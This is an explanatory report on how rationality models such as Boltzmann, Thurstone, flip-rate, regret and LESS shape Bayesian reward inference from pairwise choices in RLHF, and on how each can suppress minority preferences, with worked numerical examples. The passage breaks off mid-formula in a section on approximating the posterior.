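# Rationality models in Bayesian reward inference and their effect on minority preferences

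## How is a reward inferred from pairwise choices?

Reward inference uses the choices of people, called raters, to work out a number for each option that measures how good they consider it. This number is the option's reward. Chatbot developers rely on reward inference because almost anyone can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The developers fit a reward to many such choices and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

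People make mistakes, hesitate and disagree, so no reward agrees with every choice. The inference therefore needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how reliably a rater picks the option with the higher reward. The same choices can yield different rewards under different rationality models. The model also affects whether the choices of a group that disagrees with most raters count as information about what is good or as mistakes.

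### One rater, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. The comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. It does not record how much better the second answer seemed, or whether the rater liked the correct name or the caveat.

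For many pairs, no fact determines which reply is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues consider the polite reply clearly better, and most raters would probably agree. A rater who finds the apology grovelling has not made a mistake in the way that a rater who picks Zuma has, but the two cases look identical in the data.

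Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers, and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap. The Boltzmann model, which for pairs is the same thing as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that the rater picks A as

P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the gap. These are the probabilities of picking the better answer for a few values:

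| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 4 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

Errors under this model depend on the stakes. A rater flips a coin between equally good answers and rarely gets a lopsided pair wrong. (Other rationality models drop this link, for instance by giving the rater a fixed error rate whatever the gap.)

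The table also shows that a reward gap of 2 with β = 0.5 gives the same 73% probability as a gap of 1 with β = 1, so choices alone cannot determine the scale of the reward. They cannot determine its zero point either, because adding a constant to every reward changes no probability (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

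Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward before anyone has chosen anything. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the choices that raters in fact made, and this is where the rationality model enters. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the choices:

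posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × σ(βΔ₁) × σ(βΔ₂) × … × σ(βΔₙ),

where Δᵢ is the gap, under candidate r, between the chosen and the rejected answer in comparison i. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the update in this form. They apply it well beyond comparisons, treating a demonstration, a physical correction or even the act of switching a robot off as a choice from a set of options.

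In a simple version of the email to the professor, there are only two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 50%. The first scores the polite reply higher by 1, and the second scores the blunt reply higher by 1. If one rater picks the polite reply, the probability of the first candidate rises to 73% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 4. With β = 0 it stays at 50%, because the rater is assumed to choose at random, and random choices carry no information about the reward.

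If ten raters choose, seven might pick the polite reply and three the blunt one. Each pick multiplies the odds in its own favour by e^β, so the three blunt picks cancel three polite ones and leave four. With β = 1, the odds for politeness are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a posterior of 98%. With β = 4, the odds are almost nine million to one.

If the polite reply's reward is higher by 1 and β = 1, each rater picks the blunt reply 27% of the time, so the model predicts 2.7 blunt picks among ten raters from error alone, close to the three observed. The calculation gives the same result whether three raters consistently prefer bluntness or all ten prefer politeness and sometimes choose wrongly.

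Two candidates make a toy problem. A language model's reward is a function with a huge number of adjustable parameters, and the full posterior over such functions is usually out of reach, so developers settle for a single best guess. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer, and adjust the whole to minimise the logistic loss

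−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over the comparisons. This is the negative logarithm of the Boltzmann likelihood with β set to 1. Minimising it gives the maximum-likelihood reward, which is also the peak of the posterior if the prior is flat. The usual reward model is therefore a point estimate under the Boltzmann model, whether or not its developers think of it as Bayesian.

If the gap Δ can take any value, the estimate for the ten raters is Δ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where σ(Δ) is 70%. A point estimate does not show uncertainty, so 700 picks out of 1,000 give the same 0.85, although they are far stronger evidence. If the vote is unanimous, no finite gap maximises the likelihood. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles such cases by adding a penalty on squared rewards, which amounts to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

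Setting β to 1 is harmless if all raters are equally reliable, because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. It is a problem when reliability varies, because a single β gives a careless rater's choices the same weight as a careful rater's.

### Why the Boltzmann model became standard

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical mechanics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the formula the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. Two of its many justifications matter most here.

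One derivation uses random utility. Suppose the rater perceives each answer's reward with an error, as r(A) + ε(A) and r(B) + ε(B), and picks the answer whose perceived reward is larger. The rater then picks A exactly when ε(B) − ε(A) is less than Δ. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, their difference follows the logistic distribution, so the probability that it falls below Δ is σ(Δ). Dividing the errors by β changes this probability to σ(βΔ).

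Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument for using the Gumbel distribution: if a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel for common kinds of stimulus. If the sensation is their average, the errors are Gaussian, which gives a different model, the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, which suggests that convenience played a large part in the choice.

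The other justification is maximum entropy. Jeon and colleagues suppose that the average reward of a rater's choices falls short of the best available by a known amount. Of the many choice rules that meet this condition, they take the one with the highest entropy because it builds in the least extra information. This rule maximises −Σ p(c) log p(c) over the choice probabilities p(c), with the average reward held at its given level and the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(c) = βr(c) + constant, where β is the multiplier on the reward condition, so p(c) ∝ e^(βr(c)). For two options this is σ(βΔ) again. The shortfall determines β. With a reward gap of 1, an average loss of 0.27 gives β = 1, a loss of 0.5 gives β = 0 (coin-flipping), and β grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

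Hamilton and colleagues also give an older entropy argument that involves no psychology. If the only constraint is that each option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, maximising entropy gives the same formula. The argument uses only the total wins for each option, so the result doesn't depend on who awarded them.

These arguments are not evidence that people choose as the Boltzmann model describes. The random-utility argument assumes the shape of the error, and the entropy arguments are rules for modelling when information is missing. Luce doubted that entropy maximisation suited the study of choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often depart from the best option systematically, as with framing effects and loss aversion, whereas the Boltzmann model allows only for noise. A more basic problem for minorities is that the random-utility argument and the account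 of a rater who does well enough both describe one chooser with one reward. When the choices come from many people, the error term has to cover differences between raters as well as each rater's inconsistency.

### Minority preference groups and how they lose

A minority preference group is a set of raters who share preferences that differ from those of most raters. People who like short answers can form one, so it need not be a demographic minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes a statistical minority, which is small in number, from a reward minority, which ends up with the lowest reward. The same group can be both, as when a few raters want concise reviews and the rest want positive ones, but a large group can also be a reward minority. One person can belong to several minorities at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*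 (2026) describes a user whose tastes in formality, detail and style are all unusual, and who gets a model that matches none of them.

Such a group can be at a disadvantage before any inference begins, because developers ask too few of its members. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes employees of the developer. In one dataset it describes, 89.1% of the raters identified as male and the median age was 26. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or opaque sample can amplify bias.

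Outsiders often cannot check which raters were sampled. Google's Gemini team wrote in 2023 that it considered diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, could not establish whether these included preference data. Instructions, like recruitment, can leave a group's preferences out of the data. Raters often apply an external rubric, so their choices reveal little about their own values. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead asked 3,603 raters in five countries for their individual opinions.

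Even when a group is asked, its preferences can be lost if the inference treats its choices as errors, as happened to the three raters who liked the blunt email. The loss can be greater when a method estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the rest. Researchers do not agree on how much disagreement is error. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and add that much of it is thought to be random noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites work in which disagreement reflects real differences in preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also cites language-processing research that rejects the view that disagreement is merely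 measurement error. Both noise and real differences in preference can produce disagreement, so the rate alone does not show how much comes from each.

Pooling can override a group's preferences even if nobody mistakes its choices for noise. A pooled reward is a single reward fitted to everyone's choices without regard to who made them, so each answer gets one score, and the larger group influences it more. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users say they don't want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal. Every rater answered accurately, but the comparisons recorded only which option each one preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan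 and colleagues prove that a pooled Boltzmann fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which is an answer's average probability of being chosen over the other answers.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) found that minority preferences were under-represented in a controlled setting without noise. Keeping the groups' preferences separate during reward learning reduced the gap between the best- and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. A better model of human error would not have closed that gap, because the data contained no error.

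Finally, later policy training, the step that tunes the chatbot to score well on the reward, can amplify the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a 51% to 49% split that the reward captures perfectly. A chatbot that simply maximises this reward gives the majority's answer every time. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the original model, but Slocum and colleagues prove that the best policy under a typical penalty still turns an 80% to 20% split into 99.9999% majority output, if the original model favoured neither answer. (Their formula also uses the letter β, for the strength of the penalty. It has nothing to do with rationality.)

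Whatever the rationality model, a minority's preferences can be lost when raters are recruited, before the inference, or when the policy is trained, after it. The choice of rationality model mainly affects the two steps in between. When choices are interpreted, dissent may be mistaken for error, and when they are pooled, the majority may outvote dissenters. Better recruitment does not remove the problem in these two steps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that even with a representative pool of raters, the reward model may fail to reflect the range of their preferences.

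## Which models of rater rationality are used, and how does each change the result?

A rationality model consists of assumptions about raters' errors and about what raters compare. The Boltzmann, Thurstone and flip models differ in how the chance of a wrong choice depends on the reward gap. Regret-based choice and the LESS model keep the Boltzmann model's exponential form but change its inputs.

| Model | Probability of choosing A over B | Assumed behaviour |
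|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | σ(βΔ) | Errors become rarer as the gap grows |
| Thurstone | Φ(Δ/s) | Errors become rarer still at large gaps |
| Flip | 1 − ε if A is better, ε if B is better | Errors are equally common at every gap |
| Boltzmann with flips | ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔ) | Errors become rarer, but never rarer than ε |
| Regret | σ(β(regret of B − regret of A)) | Raters judge how far each course of action falls short of the best one |
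| LESS | σ(βΔ) for two options, a different rule for three or more | Similar options share probability |

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is the spread of the noise, and ε is the flip rate.

### How errors depend on the gap

The Thurstone model assumes Gaussian errors, with spreads s_A and s_B, in the perceived rewards of the two options. The difference between two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the probability of choosing A is Φ(Δ/√(s_A² + s_B²)). *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives this formula alongside the Boltzmann one. Unlike the plain Boltzmann model, the Thurstone model can give each option its own spread. If raters' perceptions of an answer vary widely, a wide spread moves its comparisons towards 50% without lowering its reward.

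*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the Boltzmann and Thurstone models as the logistic and probit cases of one family of regression models. According to *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), both are often the most accurate and the easiest to implement when the options have similar utility. Their predictions differ substantially at large utility gaps. Suppose the noise in both has a standard deviation of 1.81, the value implied by β = 1 in the Boltzmann model. At a gap of 8, the Boltzmann model predicts one wrong choice in about 3,000 and the Thurstone model one in about 190,000. A single contrary choice is therefore much stronger evidence against a large gap under the Thurstone model.

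The flip model treats every error as a misclick, equally likely whether the difference in reward between the options is tiny or enormous. Researchers often combine it with the Boltzmann model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips a second or two long. It combined the Boltzmann model with a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some errors when one clip is much better than the other. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this corresponds to a flip probability of ε = 0.05.

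Simulated raters often have both a rationality parameter β and a fixed probability ε of flipping their choice. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses both for its artificial teachers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) draws each rater's β from between 0.1 and 10 and ε from between 0 and 20%. Its raters' error rates are mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. This agreement only weakly supports the model, because many combinations of β and ε give the same overall error rate.

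There is little direct evidence on whether people make errors at a fixed rate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) argues that annotation errors are more common when the preference is slight, because a much better answer is fairly easy to recognize. That counts against a pure flip model. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected 1,812 choices between short clips of a delivery van on a grid. They found that adding a constant chance of a random response did not improve the fit. However, they had already discarded everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, one of the worst outcomes in the game, to not hitting one. This filter removed the kind of error that a flip rate is meant to explain.

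The flip model also limits what can be learned from choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses its result that, when choices follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, the choice probabilities determine the total reward of every option up to an added constant. The reward gap between two options is the log-odds of the choice divided by β, so an 80% to 20% split means a gap of ln(4)/β. Under the flip model with ε = 0.2, every positive gap produces that same split, so even unlimited comparisons show only how the options rank and not how much better one is than another.

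A Boltzmann fit estimates the reward gap between two options from how often raters choose the lower-reward one, so a larger minority makes the majority's preference look weaker.

### Regret instead of reward

Researchers usually assume that raters compare clips of behaviour by the reward collected during each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the approaching crash has not yet done so, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

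Their alternative measures a clip's regret, which is how much reward its actions give up compared with acting optimally. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given position onwards. Suppose each step costs a van 1 until it reaches its destination. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and the other shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so a rater who compares partial returns picks either clip with a probability of 50%. The steps towards the destination have no regret. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the van wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, the regret model gives the better clip a probability of σ(4), or 98%.

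When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues score each action by its expected result. A sensible decision therefore has no regret even if it turns out badly, and buying a lottery ticket has some even if the ticket wins.

The researchers tested both models on the van choices of the 50 people who remained of 143 recruited. The participants had learned the reward as dollar amounts, so the true reward was known. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret (lower is better). A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start, the rewards along the way and the end, reached 0.55. It gave the starting position about half the weight that the regret model assigns. People seem to follow the regret model more closely than partial return, but not exactly.

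The model used also affected the learned behaviour. With large samples of human choices, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small samples the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited choices made according to regret are always enough to determine which behaviour is optimal, whereas choices made according to partial return may not be. For instance, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 doesn't affect how clips of equal length compare on partial return, but it changes the best behaviour from reaching the destination to avoiding it forever.

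The two models are equivalent if both clips start from the same position, involve no chance and run until the task ends. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but a clarifying question does not, because its value comes from what happens next.

The regret model also raises the possibility that raters may disagree for reasons other than their values. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Two raters with identical values could then disagree about a gamble that succeeded, and a model that assumes everyone judges the same thing would treat one of them as mistaken. The experiment cannot show how either model handles real differences in values, because everyone was taught the same reward. Knox and colleagues call it convenient but flawed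 to assume that different people's preferences can simply be combined.

### Similar options and LESS

With more than two options, the Boltzmann probabilities are proportional to e^(βr), so the ratio between any two of them does not depend on the other options. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts the standard objection, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Adding a near-copy of one option should mostly take probability from the original, but the formula takes it from every option in proportion. In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed a remedy in which people eliminate options that lack some feature, so that similar options compete mainly with each other. Any current software that chooses from a list with the usual exponential formula still has this problem.

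Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction for robots that learn from human movements. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each option's weight by the density of similar options around it:

P(o) ∝ e^(βr(o)) / Σ s(o, o′),

where s(o, o′) measures how alike two options are and the sum runs over all the options. With three identical options, each one's weight falls to a third, so together they count as one.

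An experiment compared the Boltzmann model with LESS on people choosing a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

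The difference matters when inferring rewards from choices. If 41% choose the left path and the rest divide evenly among three right paths, a Boltzmann fit with β = 1 assigns the left path a reward about 0.73 higher than each right path, which is ln(0.41/0.197). The two-path group showed no such preference and, if anything, leaned slightly to the right.

With only two options, the similarity terms are equal and cancel, so LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model. Duplicates therefore cause no problem within a single pairwise comparison. They matter when raters pick the best of several answers, or when a robot treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible movements. In such cases, Boltzmann inference learns too little from a demonstration with many near-copies and too much from an unusual one.

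This error can even favour an unusual rater. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people show a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative movements. With one demonstration at a time and small samples, LESS gave more consistent results in two of the three tasks. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to a few unusual demonstrations that dominated the rest, and they leave open which model was more accurate. An unusual movement gains this influence because it lacks similar alternatives, whether or not other people disagree with it.

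### When the rationality parameter matters

Reward and β enter the Boltzmann model only as the product βΔ, so a β shared by all raters affects only the scale of a freely fitted reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves the corresponding result for two-person games, where a careful player with low stakes behaves the same as a careless player with high stakes. Fixing the overall size of the reward in advance removes the ambiguity. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of rationality is off by the same factor, but the estimated relative importance of the features does not change. This held in the paper's simulations for assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true one.

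Researchers also assume that β is positive, which excludes raters who tend to choose what they like least. Such a rater, with a negative β, makes the same choices as an ordinary rater with the opposite reward, so the choices fit either reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such perverse readings.

The value of β matters once something else, such as a prior, fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose eight of ten raters choose A, and the prior for the reward gap between A and the alternative is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable gap is 0.90 with β = 1, which predicts that 71% of raters choose A, and 0.65 with β = 0.25, which predicts 54%. With the lower β, only a very large gap could explain the vote, and the prior makes such gaps improbable. Knox and colleagues make the same point about training objectives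 with additional terms, where rescaling the reward can change its balance with those terms.

Later steps can also depend on the reward scale. In chatbot training, a larger scale weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. Christiano and colleagues avoided an arbitrary scale by normalising the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training on them.

A short list of candidate rewards also fixes the scale, because each candidate specifies the size of the reward differences between options. A simulation with a known reward fixes it in the same way. For example, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes β until about 95% of the simulated responses agree with the reward. A β chosen this way is meaningful only in relation to the rewards in that simulation.

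β also matters when it differs between raters or between comparisons. Suppose raters have β = 4 on factual questions and β = 0.5 on questions of tone, and the true gap is 1 in both cases. A fit that assumes β = 1 throughout recovers a gap of 4 for facts and 0.5 for tone. No single rescaling corrects both, so a chatbot trained on this reward would sacrifice too much tone for a small factual gain. To avoid the same mistake between raters, some methods estimate a separate β for each one.

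Jeon and colleagues show that as β approaches infinity, each choice becomes a strict constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the rejected one. If two raters choose differently from the same pair, both constraints can hold only if the two options have equal reward. The model must therefore allow for some error when people disagree, and the form of that allowance can determine which reward function is inferred.

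### Eight raters out of ten

The following example is original to this report. Ten raters compare A and B, and eight choose A. Two candidate rewards have equal prior probabilities. Under R1, A is better by 4. Under R2, B is better by only 0.1. Because the priors are equal, the posterior odds are the ratio of the probabilities of the ten choices under the two rewards.

| Rationality model | Probability under R1 (millionths) | Probability under R2 (millionths) | Posterior odds |
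|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 280 | 714 | 2.6 to 1 for R2 |
| Thurstone, same spread | 168 | 743 | 4.4 to 1 for R2 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.25 | 5,901 | 905 | 6.5 to 1 for R1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with ε = 0.05 | 2,533 | 738 | 3.4 to 1 for R1 |
| Flip, ε = 0.2 | 6,711 | 1.6 | 4,096 to 1 for R1 |

With β = 1, the Boltzmann model favours R2, the candidate that puts B ahead, although 80% of the raters chose A. Under R1, each vote for A has a probability of σ(4), or 98.2%, and each vote for B has a probability of 1.8%. The eight votes for A therefore have a joint probability of 0.86, and the two votes for B have a joint probability of 0.00032. Under R2, every vote has a probability close to 50%. R1 fits the votes for A better, but the two votes for B are so improbable under R1 that R2 fits the ten votes better overall.

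R1 loses because its gap is too large. If the gap could take any value, the best fit would be ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of A. A candidate with a gap of 3 would have beaten R2 by about 2 to 1. The two dissenters show that A is better by less than 4, not that B is better. R2 wins because it is the only other candidate.

Lowering β to 0.25 makes R1's gap of 4 behave like a gap of 1. A vote for B now has a probability of 27% instead of 1.8%, so two such votes among ten are unsurprising and R1 wins. If the gap could take any value, lowering β would have raised the best-fitting gap from 1.39 to 5.55, and A would still have ranked above B.

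Under the flip model, the sizes of the gaps don't affect the result, so the odds would be the same even if the gap under R1 were 400. Under R1, eight raters were right and two made mistakes, and under R2 the reverse is true. Each vote for A multiplies the odds for R1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote for B divides them by 4. Eight votes for A and two for B therefore multiply the odds by 4⁸⁻² = 4⁶ = 4,096.

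The row with ε = 0.05 uses the 10% random-answer rate of Christiano and colleagues. Including random answers reverses the Boltzmann result because it raises the probability of a vote for B under R1 from 1.8% to 6.6%.

### How strongly a dissenting choice pulls

The same effect appears when developers fit a reward by adjusting it step by step. Each comparison raises or lowers the fitted reward gap in proportion to the slope of its log-probability. Suppose A's fitted reward exceeds B's by Δ and a rater chooses B. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-probability of that choice is log σ(−βΔ), and its slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(βΔ). The choice therefore reduces the gap in proportion to βσ(βΔ), which is β/2 at a gap of zero and approaches β as the gap grows.

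Adding a flip rate changes the probability of choosing B to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−βΔ), and the downward force becomes

(1 − 2ε)βσ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−βΔ)].

As the gap grows, σ(−βΔ) goes to zero. The numerator vanishes while the denominator settles at ε, so the force falls to zero. At a large gap nearly all of the predicted votes for B are flips, and a slightly different gap would make them no more or less likely. With β = 1 the forces are:

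| Rationality model | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, same spread | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 2.54 |
| Boltzmann | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann with ε = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Under the Thurstone model, a dissenting choice pulls the inferred reward gap down with a force that grows without limit as the gap widens, so a few dissenters can greatly shrink a gap that would otherwise be very large. Under the Boltzmann model, this force levels off. If the model includes a flip rate of only 5%, a dissenting choice has almost no effect once the rest of the data strongly favor the other option.

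For the ordinary Boltzmann fit, HelpSteer2-Preference lists a loss of 1.31 when a choice contradicts a predicted reward gap of 1, and 3.05 when it contradicts a gap of 3. A variant multiplies the loss by the strength of preference that the rater reported. For a preference of strength 3, the second loss becomes 9.15, so a dissenter with a strong preference counts three times as much in the fit as one with a slight preference.

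The weaker pull widens the best-fitting gap in the majority's favor. For the eight-to-two vote with β = 1, the gap is 1.39 with no flips, 1.61 with ε = 0.05, 1.95 with ε = 0.1 and 2.56 with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.2, no finite gap is large enough, because the assumed flips account for both dissenters and the fit treats the vote as unanimous. The same happens whenever the assumed flip rate equals or exceeds the dissenting share.

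Allowing for slips is sensible if they are common. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared several methods on simulated choices, some of them reversed at random. With 10% to 40% of the choices reversed, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.63 for a plain Boltzmann fit and about 0.4 for two methods that assume a flip rate. With none reversed, the plain fit had an error of 0.16, against 0.31 and 0.45 for those two methods. Allowing for flips when there were none therefore made the estimates less accurate, even though all the simulated choices came from a single set of preferences.

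Luo and colleagues' own method gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. A choice counts fully at w = 1, not at all at w = 0.5, and below 0.5 it counts as a vote for the option the rater rejected. They also prove a limit on identifying flips. Even if the true gap Δ is known and each choice has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best guess about whether a single choice was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. The result assumes that all raters have the same reward. A rater who sincerely prefers B produces the same data as a flipped vote for A, and the larger the majority's gap, the more confidently the method treats that rater's choice as a flip.

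Some methods resist flipped choices without estimating how often they occur. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which the penalty on a choice and the penalty on its reverse add up to a constant C. If a candidate reward has expected loss L on clean data, flipping a share ε of the choices changes that loss to (1 − 2ε)L + εC, so the candidate with the lowest loss stays the same for any ε below one half. The Boltzmann loss does not have this property, because the sum of its two penalties increases with the reward gap between the two options.

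The algebra is the same if no rater makes a mistake but a share ε of them hold exactly the opposite preferences. A symmetric loss then selects the same reward as it would from the majority's choices alone, even if the minority is 49% of the raters.

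## How is the posterior over rewards computed?

A candidate reward's posterior probability is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all candidates. With two candidates, the sum is a single addition. If the reward can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, and *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this integral has no closed form under the Boltzmann model. Existing methods avoid or approximate it, and they differ in how much of the posterior they keep.

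In the vote on the email to the professor, seven raters chose the polite reply and three chose the blunt one. Suppose β = 1 and the prior for the reward gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior then has a mean of 0.61 in favour of politeness and a peak at 0.58, with a 14% probability that the blunt reply is better. A developer who keeps only the peak loses the information about that probability.

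### Enumeration, with a full algorithm

If there are few enough candidate rewards, a computer can score them all. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) does this for a linear reward, r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w·φ, where φ are an option's known features and w are their unknown weights. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. List the candidate weight vectors on a grid and give each a prior probability.
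2. Draw two options, A and B, and compute the difference in their features, d = φ(A) − φ(B).
3. Choose which rater to ask. (With only one rater, skip this step.)
4. Record the answer as I = +1 for A or I = −1 for B.
5. Multiply the probability of every candidate w by σ(Iβ w·d), where β belongs to the rater who answered.
6. Divide all the probabilities by their sum.
7. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w). Stop if it is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

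Suppose a reward has two features, politeness and brevity, and each weight can be −1, 0 or 1. There are nine candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 1/9. A rater with β = 1 prefers a long, polite email to a short, blunt one, so d = (1, −1). The probabilities that the rater values politeness and that the rater dislikes brevity both rise from 33% to 47%, because either could explain the choice. The rater then prefers a polite email to a blunt one of the same length, so d = (1, 0). The probability that the rater values politeness rises to 61%, and the probability that the rater dislikes brevity falls to 45%.

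Enumeration keeps the whole posterior, up to the spacing of the grid, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 21 values per weight, three weights need 9,261 candidates and ten weights need about 17 trillion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA.

### Approximations for larger rewards

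Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the grid with a random walk. In its Metropolis-Hastings form, the computer repeatedly proposes a small change to the current weights and compares the new score with the old one. If a step and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the computer always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts a change that halves it with a probability of one half. The total cancels out of this comparison, so the computer doesn't need to calculate it. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited points form a sample from the posterior that reflects any skew or second peak. Wang and colleagues note that this can take tens of thousands of steps.

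The Laplace approximation is much cheaper. It finds the peak and fits a bell curve to the curvature there. For a linear reward and a normal prior with precision λ (one over its variance), the curvature is

H = λI + β² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ,

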